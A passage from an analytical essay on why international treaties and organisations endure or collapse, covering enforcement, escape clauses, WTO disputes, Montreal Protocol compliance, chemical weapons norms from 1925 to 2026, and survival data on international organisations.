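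Several well-known treaties look shallow by this standard. The 1972 interim agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union froze land-based missile launchers at roughly their existing numbers and allowed increases at sea. Its successor, SALT II, would have let the two sides' total number of nuclear weapons rise by 50 to 70 per cent. Most of the cuts in ozone-damaging chemicals came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol. Barrett agrees that industrial countries would have wanted to ban these chemicals anyway, but credits the treaty with bringing in poorer countries and stopping production from moving to states outside it.

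A better test is to follow one set of rules as it becomes more demanding. If Downs and colleagues are right, enforcement should become stronger at the same time, and in trade it did. Under the old GATT procedure, a state that lost a dispute could block the ruling. When governments agreed to much deeper commitments in the 1990s and created the World Trade Organization, they also made rulings take effect unless every member rejected them, and made permission to retaliate automatic. The European Union's members likewise gave its court more power as they integrated further. This pattern fits the argument, but it does not establish whether deeper commitments or stronger enforcement came first. States that trust one another may also be readier to accept both.

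Oil tankers provide more direct evidence. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited how much oil ships could discharge at sea, but discharges ran at three to thirty times the limit. From 1978, a new convention required tankers to have separate ballast tanks, which keep ballast water away from the oil. The tanks were expensive and reduced the space for cargo, but compliance was almost perfect. An inspector can see whether a ship has the tanks, and a port can turn away or detain a ship that lacks the certificate. A day's detention cost the operator about $20,000, far more than the usual fines. The new rules therefore made violations costly as well as easy to detect, although the managerial school credits the improvement to transparency.

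The Washington Naval Treaty had neither advantage. Downs and colleagues describe it as both the most ambitious arms agreement of its kind and the most violated. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by 20 per cent, and the United States built two aircraft carriers of nearly 36,000 tons when the limit was 33,000. American officials missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics discouraged them from acting on those they knew about or suspected. Even so, the treaty survived in law until Japan gave notice to end it.

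The strongest counterexamples to the selection argument are the arms treaties signed between 1987 and 1991. One abolished a whole class of American and Soviet missiles, another sharply reduced conventional forces in Europe, and a third, START, cut strategic warheads by about 40 per cent. None provided for penalties. Downs and colleagues concede that deep agreements without enforcement exist, but doubt that these were as deep as they look, because the Soviet government whose behaviour serves as the baseline no longer existed. Their doubt is reasonable in the Soviet case, but it exposes a weakness in the argument. Nobody can observe what states would have done without a treaty, so a defender of enforcement can always say that a successful treaty must have been shallow.

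Barrett replies that the dispute overlooks participation. If most treaties achieve little, it may be because states that would have to make real sacrifices never join, and stronger penalties for members would not change that. Downs and colleagues acknowledge that changes in technology, prices and ideas have done more for cooperation than dispute settlement and enforcement combined. They still insist on enforcement, partly because governments know how to use it, whereas nobody knows how to change ideas on demand.

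Even so, the selection argument is a good reason not to infer from a clean record that a treaty is resilient. Members of an undemanding treaty may comply for decades without learning whether they would detect or punish a serious violation. Governments may also prefer weak penalties. Downs and colleagues explain that in trade, leaders know a recession or a new foreign competitor may one day bring irresistible demands for protection from their own industries. They therefore set penalties high enough to prevent constant cheating, but low enough that they can break the rules themselves when they need to.

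## Explanations from flexibility

Governments that set penalties low so that they can break their own rules later gain flexibility. Two groups of scholars think that flexibility can help a treaty last. The managerial school holds that most violators don't intend to break the rules, so help and persuasion sustain a treaty better than sanctions do. The design school holds that any government may face pressure at home that it cannot resist, so a treaty lasts longer if it lets a party deviate temporarily but imposes some penalty for doing so.

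### Violations that nobody planned

In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) give the classic statement of the managerial view. They assume that states generally intend to keep their treaties, but admit that nobody can test this statistically, because it is unclear how to weigh, for instance, Iraq's respect for its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They defend the assumption as more useful than the realist one for improving compliance, and offer three common reasons why states appear to break treaties.

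Ambiguity is one source of flexibility. Drafters cannot foresee every case, and they sometimes settle a dispute with words that each side can read its own way. GATT, the postwar trade agreement, prohibited import quotas. When American steelmakers demanded protection from Japanese competition, the Nixon administration's lawyers devised an arrangement under which Japanese producers "volunteered" to sell less in the United States. Because the government had not imposed a quota, lawyers could argue either way about whether it had broken the rule.

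Governments also violate treaties because they lack the capacity to comply. Any government can stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere simply by deciding to, but to cut sulphur emissions it needs laws, inspectors and some control over power companies. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, only about half its members had fully reported their consumption of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main chemicals it restricts. Most of the others were developing countries that could not collect the figures without help.

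Last, industries take years to change, so compliance measured during the transition will look worse than it is. Drafters can allow for this by starting with light obligations and adding to them. The 1985 ozone convention required little more than cooperation on research and policy. The 1987 Montreal Protocol added a 50 per cent cut in CFCs by 2000, and in 1990 the parties raised the cut to a complete phase-out.

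If these are the usual causes, punishment will rarely address them. Chayes and Chayes prefer clearer rules, technical and financial help, and questioning that makes a suspected violator explain itself. As the other parties deal with each excuse, the violator has to choose between complying and openly defying the treaty, which is uncomfortable even for a powerful state.

They also argue that a treaty needs only an acceptable level of compliance, much as the police tolerate drivers who go slightly over the speed limit. Their main example is the 1972 treaty restricting American and Soviet defences against ballistic missiles. It required each side to place early-warning radars on the edge of its territory, facing outwards. The Soviet Union built one near Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border and pointing across Siberia. The United States protested for years but never seriously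 pursued withdrawal from the treaty, because the radar did not threaten the central bargain that neither side would deploy missile defences. The Soviet government eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar. However, the United States did not rely on persuasion alone, since it had made later arms agreements conditional on resolving the dispute.

Chayes and Chayes accept that a treaty may collapse once violations reach a critical level. Governments that sense this danger may respond strongly even to lawful conduct. In 1989 the parties to the convention on trade in endangered species banned commercial trade in ivory. Any party could lawfully exempt itself, but an exemption for Japan, a major importer, would have made the ban largely ineffective. The United States hinted at trade sanctions, and other parties indicated that Japan might lose its chance to host their next conference.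 Japan accepted the ban.

### What an escape should cost

George Downs and David Rocke argue in *Optimal Imperfection?* (1995) that governments can prepare for pressure at home by agreeing on weak penalties, but they then get less cooperation. In *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001), Rosendorff and Milner consider a different remedy, the escape clause, which lets a party suspend an obligation for a time without violating the treaty. The party accepts a penalty for using the clause and then returns to full compliance. The others do not retaliate, partly because they may need the clause themselves later.

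The clause works because a government must give something up to use it. In the repeated game, a state gets 3 a year while both comply and 1 a year after the treaty breaks down. With a discount factor of 0.9, keeping the treaty is worth 2 a year from next year onwards, or 18 in today's terms. Suppose that breaking the rules for one year brings a government an extra 2 in an ordinary year, but 25 in an emergency, when a large industry is about to fail. Without an escape clause, the government complies in ordinary years, because 2 is less than 18, but breaks the treaty in an emergency, because 25 is more than 18. If two such governments each face a one-in-ten chance of an emergency every year, the first emergency will come after about five years on average.

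The table shows what the government does if the treaty has an escape clause.

| Price of escape | Ordinary year (gain of 2) | Emergency (gain of 25) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Uses the clause | Uses the clause |
| 10 | Complies | Uses the clause, then returns |
| 20 | Complies | Breaks the treaty |

At a price of 1, the treaty survives legally but has almost no effect, since both governments use the clause every year. At a price of 20, neither government would use the clause, because a government that breaks the treaty loses only 18. The price must therefore be between 2 and 18, though this ignores the effect of later emergencies on the treaty's value, which would move the upper limit somewhat. The right price also depends on how patient governments are. With a discount factor of 0.8, the treaty's future is worth only 8, and a government in an emergency would rather break the treaty than pay 10.

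A penalty for using an escape clause also helps to separate real emergencies from invented ones. Governments know more about the political pressure they face than their partners do, a situation Bagwell and Staiger (2004) model in *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure and the GATT/WTO Escape Clause*. Without a penalty, any government could exaggerate its difficulties, whereas willingness to bear one is evidence of need. In Rosendorff and Milner's model, the organisation only has to tell the other members whether the state using the clause has borne the penalty, and does not have to enforce it. The other members treat a state that has not borne it as a violator.

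Escape clauses may also make treaties easier to conclude. The political scientist James Fearon points out that governments bargain harder over terms they expect to last. A clause that lets them adjust later leaves less at stake in the initial negotiations. Barbara Koremenos, another member of the design school, makes a similar case for treaties that expire after a set period or that the parties regularly renegotiate. Rosendorff and Milner, however, think reopening a whole agreement is usually harder and less likely to succeed than using an escape clause.

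Their evidence mostly concerns when states write escape clauses, not how long the treaties last. These clauses are common in trade and currency agreements, where prices and politics can change suddenly. Biffi and Winkler also find that negotiators who face volatile politics at home add protective provisions to trade agreements. This fits the theory, but it does not show that the agreements would have collapsed without those provisions.

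### Safeguards and retaliation in trade

GATT's escape clause, Article XIX, allowed a member to restrict imports that were causing "serious injury" to one of its industries. The member had to compensate the exporting countries, or they could retaliate to an equivalent extent. This discouraged governments from using the clause. They invoked it only 150 times between 1950 and 1994, according to Rosendorff and Milner, but have used antidumping duties more than 2,000 times since 1970. These duties are tariffs on goods that a foreign firm allegedly sells at an unfairly low price, and they require no compensation. Governments also arranged more "voluntary" limits on exports of the kind Nixon's lawyers had devised.

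The theory predicts that governments will break a treaty when its escape clause is too burdensome to use. Under GATT, they mostly found an easier way around the rules, which kept the agreement in force but weakened its effect on behaviour. When governments created the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 1995, they banned voluntary export limits and made the escape clause less burdensome. A member can now impose a lawful safeguard, the WTO's term for a restriction under this clause, for up to three years without paying compensation or facing retaliation. Rosendorff and Milner see this change as evidence that governments deliberately adjust how burdensome escape is. But members have since opened thousands of antidumping investigations and only a few hundred safeguard investigations, so easing the clause did not draw most governments away from antidumping.

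Members can also grant a waiver, which excuses one of them from an obligation. In 1955 the United States obtained a waiver with no time limit for its restrictions on farm imports. The waiver may have helped keep the largest trading nation committed to GATT, but made it harder for the United States to ask others to open their farm markets. It lasted until the WTO replaced the old rules four decades later.

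Under WTO rules, authorised retaliation must be equivalent to the harm done, so it can act as a price for continuing a violation. The European Union kept its ban on hormone-treated beef after losing a case, and from 1999 it accepted American duties on about $117 million of its exports a year. Retaliation can also persuade a government to stop. In March 2002 President George W. Bush imposed safeguard tariffs of up to 30 per cent on steel. The WTO's Appellate Body, which heard appeals in trade disputes, ruled the tariffs unlawful in November 2003. The European Union was ready to retaliate against about $2.2 billion of American goods, and Bush lifted the tariffs that December. By then the tariffs had protected American steelmakers for about twenty months, and the United States had paid nothing for it.

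This system depended on the Appellate Body, which had seven seats and needed three members to hear a case. The United States complained that the body had exceeded its authority, and it blocked new appointments until too few members remained in December 2019. A government that loses a case can now appeal to a body that cannot hear it, which prevents the ruling from taking effect and the winner from getting permission to retaliate. Indonesia did this in 2022 after losing a case about its ban on exporting nickel ore. The European Union, China and others set up a substitute appeals procedure in 2020, and more than fifty WTO members now take part, but the United States does not.

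By the start of 2026 the Appellate Body's seats had been empty for more than five years. In 2025 the United States also raised tariffs on most of its trading partners well above the ceilings it had accepted. The WTO still legally exists, and none of its 166 members has left. Its effect on behaviour is harder to judge. Many governments still apply its tariff limits to one another, which supports the managerial expectation that states go on complying when others don't. But the largest importer no longer faces the agreed consequences of deviating, so the design school would expect others to deviate more often.

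### Russia and the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol has the best-known managerial procedure. A committee of ten parties looks into suspected non-compliance and makes recommendations to the annual meeting of the parties. A government can also report its own non-compliance. The parties can then offer help, issue a caution, or suspend rights under the treaty, including rights to trade and funding.

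The committee's early work mostly concerned missing data. Victor (1996), in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure*, counts sixteen cases in which the committee invited persistent offenders to explain themselves. Four did not cooperate, but half of those it questioned brought data to the meeting or sent it shortly before. Mauritania responded almost immediately when it faced losing its funding.

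Russia was a much harder case. It was the main supplier of ozone-depleting chemicals to its region, and as an industrialised party it had to phase out CFCs by 1 January 1996. It had met its earlier targets, but Werksman (1996), in *Compliance and Transition*, reports that this was because its industry had collapsed, as the Russian government acknowledged. Russia warned the other parties in October 1994 that it might miss the deadline, and later asked for up to five more years, financial help and no new limits on its trade. It argued that the Soviet Union, not Russia, had ratified the original protocol, and that the Soviet collapse was beyond its control.

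The committee treated Russia's statement as a self-report. In December 1995 the parties refused a formal extension but accepted that the phase-out would be gradual. They recommended financial help and limited Russia's exports of the chemicals, but let it keep supplying certain former Soviet republics as long as those republics did not resell them. Russia objected and demanded a vote. The meeting adopted the decision anyway, under a practice that Werksman calls "consensus minus one", so Russia could not veto it.

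The money came from the Global Environment Facility (GEF), which released it in stages and consulted the committee about Russia's progress. Russia's consumption of CFCs, weighted by the damage they do to the ozone layer, fell from 20,990 tonnes in 1995 to 12,345 in 1996, according to UNEP's *Decision X/26*, which the parties adopted in 1998. They agreed to treat Russia as a party in good standing as long as it kept to its plan, and warned it of trade measures if it did not.

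Helping consumers of CFCs was not enough while Russian factories kept selling them cheaply, so donors funded a separate scheme, costing about $26 million, to close the seven producers. The World Bank's *Implementation Completion Report* (2004) puts the GEF's total grant at about $52 million, including nearly $8 million for the closures. Production of ozone-depleting chemicals still doubled between 1998 and 2000, from 14,196 to 28,975 weighted tonnes. Russia missed its targets for 1999 and 2000, but its figures for 2001 confirmed that it had stopped producing and consuming the main controlled substances, as UNEP's *Decision XIV/35* records. Russia took about the five years it had originally requested, although it never gained a legal right to them.

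The Russian case is a good example of managerial methods, but it is weak evidence that a treaty can do without enforcement. Russia depended on foreign goodwill and money. Leaving would have exposed it to the protocol's trade restrictions on non-parties, which Werksman counts among the likely reasons it stayed. Victor finds that the committee's own influence was evident only where parties could comply fairly easily. Downs and colleagues would add that the protocol demanded little of most rich countries, so they could be patient. But threatening Russia with punishment would not have given it the money to pay for new factories. Werksman expected the GEF's money to matter more than the export limits, which were worded so loosely that it was unclear whether they amounted to a ban.

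### The return of CFC-11

A later, secret violation involved CFC-11, a chemical once widely used to make insulating foam. Developing countries had to stop producing it by 2010. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported in the journal *Nature* that the concentration of CFC-11 in the air was falling more slowly than expected. They calculated that annual global emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, after 2012. Old foam and refrigerators could not easily explain the increase, so somebody was probably producing the chemical again.

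In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues combined measurements from South Korea and Japan with models of the wind to trace much of the rise in CFC-11 emissions. They found that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, which accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had reported that eighteen Chinese companies admitted using CFC-11 in foam because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

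China inspected foam makers, closed illegal plants and prosecuted some offenders. By 2019 global emissions had fallen to about 52,000 tonnes, close to their level before the rise, and emissions from eastern China had returned to their earlier level. The other parties imposed no sanctions on China.

Detection took about five years, and the violation ended soon after scientists exposed it. The managerial school can fairly claim this as a success, since private firms were breaking Chinese law and the government needed to improve its policing. But China had money at stake as well as its reputation. The protocol's fund for developing countries had agreed in 1999 to pay it $150 million to close its CFC plants, and China expected further support for phasing out other chemicals. The case also depended on luck, since the monitoring stations happened to be downwind of eastern China. Scientists have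 not fully located the rest of the increase.

### When tolerance invites more violations

Leniency is risky when a government breaks a rule to find out how others will react. Before building its radar at Krasnoyarsk, the Soviet Union had placed others as far as 400 kilometres from its borders, so it was debatable whether they were on the edge of its territory. The United States did not react, and Chayes and Chayes report that some observers thought this encouraged the Soviet Union to build the Krasnoyarsk radar further inland.

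Russia's conduct over CFCs was different because Russia announced the problem before the deadline, gave reasons and accepted a timetable that others could check. The parties also kept recording that it was in breach, so their patience did not create a new rule that others could invoke. They were lenient again after Russia exported 70.2 tonnes of a related group of chemicals to a non-party in 2009. UNEP's *Decision XXIII/27* records that no further action was necessary because Russia had tightened its regulations.

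Tolerance is also safer when the harm builds up slowly. A few years of extra CFC emissions delay the recovery of the ozone layer, and exporters can receive compensation for sales they lose to a temporary tariff. But during a temporary suspension of an arms treaty, one party may gain a military lead that the others cannot later reverse. This may be why the main Cold War arms treaties had no escape clauses, though some allowed a party to withdraw after giving notice. Another explanation, from Rosendorff and Milner, is that leaders face fewer sudden demands from voters and industries over weapons than over trade. If they are right, negotiators could add escape clauses to an arms treaty whenever domestic politics required it. But if the danger is an irreversible lead, compensation would not make a temporary suspension safe for the other parties.

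## Explanations from habit, staff and norms

In the explanations from power, enforcement and flexibility, governments respond to a violation by reconsidering whether the treaty still serves them. Other scholars think this calculation changes as an institution ages, because the institution gains support that may outlast the interests that led governments to create it.

### Why leaving becomes expensive

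Path dependence is the tendency of early choices to make later alternatives harder to adopt. The political scientist Paul Pierson borrowed the idea from economists, who used it to explain why people keep using a technology after a better one appears. Switching is hard partly because of the adaptation that Eilstrup-Sangiovanni describes, since governments that have adjusted to one set of rules would lose by a change. Officials also learn to run the existing system well, and would make beginners' mistakes with a replacement. Some rules also become more useful to each state as more states follow them, which economists call a coordination effect.

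Suppose twenty states follow the same shipping rules, and each gains 1 a year for every other state that uses them. A better set of rules would give each state 1.5 for every other state that adopts it. If all twenty keep the old rules, each gets 19, and a state that switches alone gets nothing. A state gains by switching only after eight others have switched, when it would get 12 under the new rules and 11 under the old ones. One departure therefore does little damage, but if eight states left together, all the others could follow.

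Effects like these are a plausible reason why the Allies revived the old Rhine commission in 1945. Skippers, harbour authorities and river police already knew its rules, and a new body would have had to teach them new ones. But the Danube commission, despite eighty years of routine, did not survive once the Soviet Union controlled the river.

Coordination does much less to protect a treaty that forbids something states want to do. A skipper gains nothing by keeping to the wrong side of a river, but a state that hides a banned weapon gains more if its rivals have given theirs up. Adaptation can still help, because a government that has closed its weapons factories and let its specialists retire needs time to start again, which gives the other parties time to notice.

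### What permanent staff add

An organisation's officials have jobs and expertise to protect, and they can lobby to keep it open, as the directors of the Bank for International Settlements did in the 1940s. When its original task ends, they can also look for a new one and for members willing to fund it. Organisations with large secretariats tend to last longer.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the 1993 treaty banning those weapons, is a recent example. Its largest task was to verify that members destroyed their declared stockpiles, which they finished doing in 2023. The OPCW has remained active since. In its *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, in November 2026, the British government backed a budget with 241 inspections under the treaty's chemical industry rules, more capacity to analyse biological toxins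 and continued work in Syria. Britain also gave money for emergency exercises in Africa.

Staff still depend on member states for their authority. In 2025, for example, OPCW experts confirmed that there was tear gas on the front line in Ukraine. According to Arms Control Today's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine*, the secretariat said its mandate was to check whether grenades had been found there, not where they came from. A busy secretariat is also poor evidence that a treaty affects behaviour, because OPCW staff were working on Syria in the same years that its government was using gas.

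### How a norm can outlast violations

A norm is a shared standard of proper conduct. Friedrich Kratochwil and John Ruggie argued in 1986 that a norm can remain valid while states break it, much as a murder does not show that a society accepts murder. *Taboo or Not Taboo* (Price 2013) applies this argument to chemical weapons. Whether the norm remains valid depends on how the violator justifies the act and how others respond. If the violator denies the act or claims an exception, and others condemn it, both sides have treated the norm as binding. A norm is at greater risk when a state openly claims the right to break it and nobody objects.

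Percy and Sandholtz (2022), in *Why norms rarely die*, re-examine four norms that other scholars had pronounced dead or dying: the norms against torture, mercenaries and unrestricted submarine warfare, and the norm requiring states to declare war. They find that these norms became obsolete, were replaced or were modified, but did not die. In their view, norms survive even widespread violation because they belong to larger structures of related norms, and they die only when the whole area of activity they regulate vanishes.

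However, they count a norm as dead only if it has ceased to "exist in any form", so a norm that governments have narrowed until it protects few people would still count as alive. The finding is therefore mostly about whether norms persist, and provides less evidence about their effect on behaviour.

Simmons and Jo (2019), in *Measuring Norms and Normative Contestation*, suggest that some norms are sturdier than others because their supporters are more diverse, like the holdings in a varied investment portfolio. If every state that supported a ban on war crimes faced the same kind of rebellion, all of them might abandon the ban together. Supporters with different interests, including courts, campaign groups and even rebel movements, are unlikely to drop out at the same time.

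Violations can also make a norm more precise. Lesch (2023), in *From Norm Violations to Norm Development*, traces how this happened with torture. In 1967 four governments filed complaints against the Greek military regime with the European Commission of Human Rights, and the case came to include allegations of torture. Human rights law did not yet define torture, so the commission had to write a definition before it could rule. It described torture as generally an aggravated form of inhuman treatment, inflicted for a purpose such as extracting a confession. Greece left the Council of Europe before the other members could expel it, but the definition went on to influence the UN Convention against Torture of 1984. Later, a UN committee found that Israel and the United States had violated that convention, and in 2008 it issued a general comment confirming that the ban has no exceptions.

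Lesch concludes that these institutions shaped the norm more than powerful states did but did not always strengthen it. In 1976 the European commission ruled that five British interrogation techniques in Northern Ireland, including hooding and sleep deprivation, amounted to torture. Two years later the European Court of Human Rights called them ill-treatment but not torture. US Justice Department lawyers cited that judgment in 2002 to argue for a narrow definition of torture. Lesch's evidence concerns the wording of the rules, not how many people governments tortured.

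### How norms decay

*How Norms Die* (Kutz 2014) studies how the United States came to permit harsh interrogation and targeted killing after the attacks of September 2001, although its norms against torture and assassination had seemed secure. Kutz suggests that limits on force hold best among professionals who are somewhat insulated from politics and expect to act consistently over many years. In a democracy, public panic can undermine these limits, especially when leaders claim that the public interest overrides the law. Democracies may therefore adopt such norms more readily than dictatorships but still lose them quickly. Kutz allows that a norm can revive, as the norm against torture arguably did when President Obama banned cruel treatment of detainees in 2009.

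In an essay also called *How Norms Die*, Fazal and Gunitsky argue that norms can die slowly or quickly. In the slow process, states test a norm with limited violations and meet a weak response. Russia, for example, annexed Crimea rather than all of Ukraine, and appealed to self-determination to justify it. In the fast process, powerful states stop regarding a practice as legitimate, as happened with colonialism after 1945. Their account brings the norm explanation close to the realist one, because in both the preferences of the strongest states decide how long a norm lasts.

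The wording of a norm may also matter. Panke and Petersohn find that when challengers are stronger than defenders and circumstances are changing, a precise norm disappears because nobody can reinterpret it to fit the new circumstances. A vague norm in a stable setting survives strong challenges. This is a problem for drafters of arms treaties, because inspectors need precise limits to check compliance.

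The two camps disagree partly because they measure different things. Percy and Sandholtz ask whether a standard persists over decades, while Kutz asks whether it controls policy at a particular time. A torture ban that lapses for eight years and then returns counts as surviving by the first measure, but it did not protect the people tortured during the lapse.

### Chemical weapons from 1925 to 2013

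The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons in war after the gas attacks of the First World War. Price attributes the ban partly to fear that aircraft would drop gas on cities. States could still make and store the weapons, many reserved the right to retaliate in kind, and no organisation existed to investigate violations.

Italy broke the protocol about ten years later, when its aircraft attacked Ethiopian soldiers and civilians with mustard gas in 1935 and 1936. Italian officials denied it or called it a reprisal for atrocities, and the League of Nations did not stop the war. The protocol stayed in force even though it had no staff to defend it. In the Second World War, Germany, Britain and the United States held large stocks of gas but did not use them on the battlefield against one another. Japan did use gas in China, which could not retaliate with gas. Fear of retaliation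 explains this pattern at least as well as the norm against using gas does.

Tezcür and Horschig compare chemical attacks from the colonial wars of the 1920s to the war in Syria. They argue that the norm against chemical weapons was never universal, because how strongly outsiders reacted depended on who the victims were. Price agrees that governments quietly tolerated states' use of gas outside the industrialised world.

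Other states showed the same tolerance toward Iraq's gas attacks in the 1980s, on Iranian troops and then on its own Kurdish population. In 1988 the UN Security Council noted that the use of gas against Iranians had become "more intense and frequent", but it imposed no sanctions. The protocol was still in force but had almost no effect on Iraq.

Governments then wrote a much stronger rule, the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997. It bans possession as well as use, and it created the OPCW to inspect member states. Price regards the convention as a response to Iraq's attacks. The end of the Cold War probably mattered too, since it removed the main reason for the American and Soviet stockpiles. The convention now has 193 parties, and only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan have not ratified it.

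### Syria's violations

On 21 August 2013 a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed 1,429 people by the American government's count and at least 350 by a British one. President Obama threatened air strikes. Russia proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons instead, and Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention on 14 September. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) records that inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities Syria had declared, and that other states destroyed the declared chemicals shipped abroad in 2014.

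Price wrote that autumn that the attack had reinforced the taboo. Both sides in the war denied using gas, governments condemned it widely, and one of the few states outside the convention had joined. The OPCW also took on a task and won the Nobel Peace Prize. But the attacks went on, mostly with improvised chlorine bombs. Schneider and Lütkefend (2019), in *Nowhere to Hide*, count at least 336 over the course of the war. GPPi, the Berlin institute that published their study, attributes about 98 per cent of them to the government and dates roughly 90 per cent to after Ghouta.

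After another sarin attack in April 2017, Price conceded in Good Authority that the weak response had been a serious failure and had no doubt encouraged President Assad. A joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW had found the Syrian government responsible for at least three attacks, but Russia used its Security Council veto to shield Syria. The investigation's mandate ended in November 2017.

In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted to let the organisation's staff identify attackers, so these violations enlarged its powers, much as Lesch would expect. According to Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*, the new team found in April 2020 reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had used sarin twice and chlorine once at Latamenah in March 2017. The OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria ninety days to declare its remaining weapons and correct its original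 declaration, and Syria did neither. In April 2021 the members took away Syria's right to vote and hold office, by 87 votes to 15 with 34 abstentions, as Asharq Al-Awsat reported. No member had received such a penalty before, according to Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026).

The suspension came more than seven years after Syria joined, and all of Syria's obligations remained in place. It probably did little to stop the attacks, which had largely ended once the government retook most of the territory it was fighting for.

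Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government opened the sites and archives. The OPCW suspected more than a hundred locations beyond the 26 Syria had declared, and in May 2026 it reported finding dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Under the 2021 decision, Syria could regain its rights only by meeting all the demands made in 2020. The members relaxed this requirement in OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), which let the Executive Council consider progress and said the decision set no precedent. The council restored Syria's rights by consensus on 9 July 2026, although 19 of the 26 problems with its declaration remained unresolved. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 chemical munitions.

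This is good evidence for the argument about secretariats. Staff kept the file open through what the OPCW's director-general called eleven years of obstruction, and were ready when a cooperative government took over. However, that government came to power through a rebel victory rather than because of the treaty.

### Tear gas and poisonings

Other violations have continued. Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile of chemical weapons, nearly 40,000 tonnes, in 2017. A year later, a Novichok nerve agent poisoned the former spy Sergei Skripal in England. Britain attributes the attack to Russia, and the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Erosion of the Norm of Using Chemical Weapons* (2025) treats it as a sign that the norm is weakening.

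The dispute in Ukraine is about tear gas, which police may use but the convention prohibits as a method of warfare. Ukraine has recorded more than 14,000 cases since 2022 in which it says Russia used munitions filled with tear gas or other toxic chemicals, according to Reuters' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use*. In November 2026 thirty-four countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop. Russia also failed for the fourth time to win a seat on the Executive Council, receiving 46 votes to Poland's 117 and Estonia's 111, according to UA.NEWS's *Russia lost the election to the OPCW's governing body*.

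Russia denies the accusation and makes the same one against Ukraine. It has asked the OPCW to send experts under the convention's provisions, according to Sputnik (2026), a Russian state news agency. The norm is holding by Price's test, because the accused state appeals to it and others condemn the conduct. Britain nevertheless told the same conference that the norm was under more pressure than at any time since 1993.

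### Whether the norm restrained anyone

Most armies may have given up gas because it was of little use to them, as the historian Bret Devereaux argues in ACOUP's *Why Don't We Use Chemical Weapons Anymore?* (2020). Modern forces disperse, move quickly and carry protective equipment, so explosives do more damage than gas for the same effort. Devereaux also notes that the states that have recently used gas lack first-rate armies. John Mueller, writing for the Cato Institute, adds that wounds from conventional weapons in the First World War were ten to twelve times more likely to be fatal than gas injuries. If Devereaux and Mueller are right, strong states give up little by obeying the ban, and their compliance is weak evidence that norms can restrain states.

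Gas is more useful against people without protection. An article in War on the Rocks cites Rhodesia and Syria as evidence of its value against insurgents. Schneider and Lütkefend describe gas attacks as part of the Syrian government's strategy of punishing civilians in rebel areas. Tear gas can also help a large modern army. Western intelligence agencies found that Russian troops used it to drive Ukrainians out of their trenches and then shot at them.

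The fair test of the norm is therefore what governments do when gas would help them and they could get it. Syria used it hundreds of times. Price replies that no "stampede" of other violators followed, and many governments have fought insurgents since 1993 without gas. Some may have held back because of the norm. Others had enough firepower without gas, which Tezcür and Horschig suggest was also why France did not use it in Algeria. Others had no stocks, which may be due to the convention even if it is not due to the norm.

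The norm had a clearer effect on outsiders. Around 100,000 people had died in Syria by conventional means before Ghouta, and Price notes that no country was contemplating intervention until the gas attacks. Chelsea German, in *The Chemical Weapons Convention and Norm Enforcement*, also compares the reaction to sarin with the reaction to other abuses, and suggests that the convention accounts for the difference. This comparison is useful because the war and the government are the same. However, Syria gave up its declared weapons because the United States threatened air strikes. The norm helped determine which atrocity would provoke that threat.

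The norm may also have affected which chemicals governments chose. Chlorine has many lawful uses and tear gas is standard police equipment, so both are easier to deny or excuse than sarin. Supporters of the norm can argue that violators were avoiding the most shocking breaches. This seems to fit Fazal and Gunitsky's idea of a challenge at the edges of a norm, which becomes dangerous if the response is weak. Condemnation has not yet stopped the use of chemicals in Ukraine. The OPCW first confirmed tear gas at the front in November 2024 (OPCW 2025), and two years later Britain said that Russian forces were still using toxic chemicals there.

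## What two centuries of data show

Well-known cases such as NATO and the ban on chemical weapons cannot show how often institutions survive, because scholars mostly study those that have survived. To correct this, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and others have compiled data on organisations of every kind, including ones that almost everyone has forgotten.

Studies of how long international organisations last mainly use survival analysis, which estimates how the risk of ending varies with age and other traits. The method includes organisations that still exist, even though their final lifespans are unknown. Averaging only the lifespans of those that have ended would be misleading. An organisation founded in 1990 that still existed in 2015 counts as having faced the risk for 25 years without ending. The risk at a given age is called the hazard. If 100 organisations reach their tenth year and 3 end during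 it, the hazard for that year is 3 per cent. A common version of the method, the Cox proportional hazards model, estimates how much a trait multiplies the hazard. If the figure for security organisations is 2, they are twice as likely to end at any given age as otherwise similar organisations in the comparison group.

### Which organisations end

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's *Death of international organizations* (2018) found that 218 of 561 international organisations, or 39 per cent, had ended by 2015. Her 2021 article, which uses a revised version of the data, puts the number at 216. Of the original 218, governments replaced 61 with successors, dissolved 58, stopped using 48 and merged 40 into other bodies. Only four ended because their treaties expired. About half of the organisations that ended did so within twenty years of their founding.

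Security organisations were more than twice as likely to end as technical ones, such as those that set standards or support scientific research. This gap depends partly on whether an organisation replaced by a successor counts as having ended. The risk for security organisations is significantly higher than for economic ones only if replaced organisations count as survivors. Governments unhappy with a technical body usually still need its services and hand the work to a new one, whereas an alliance that has lost its enemy often has no successor.

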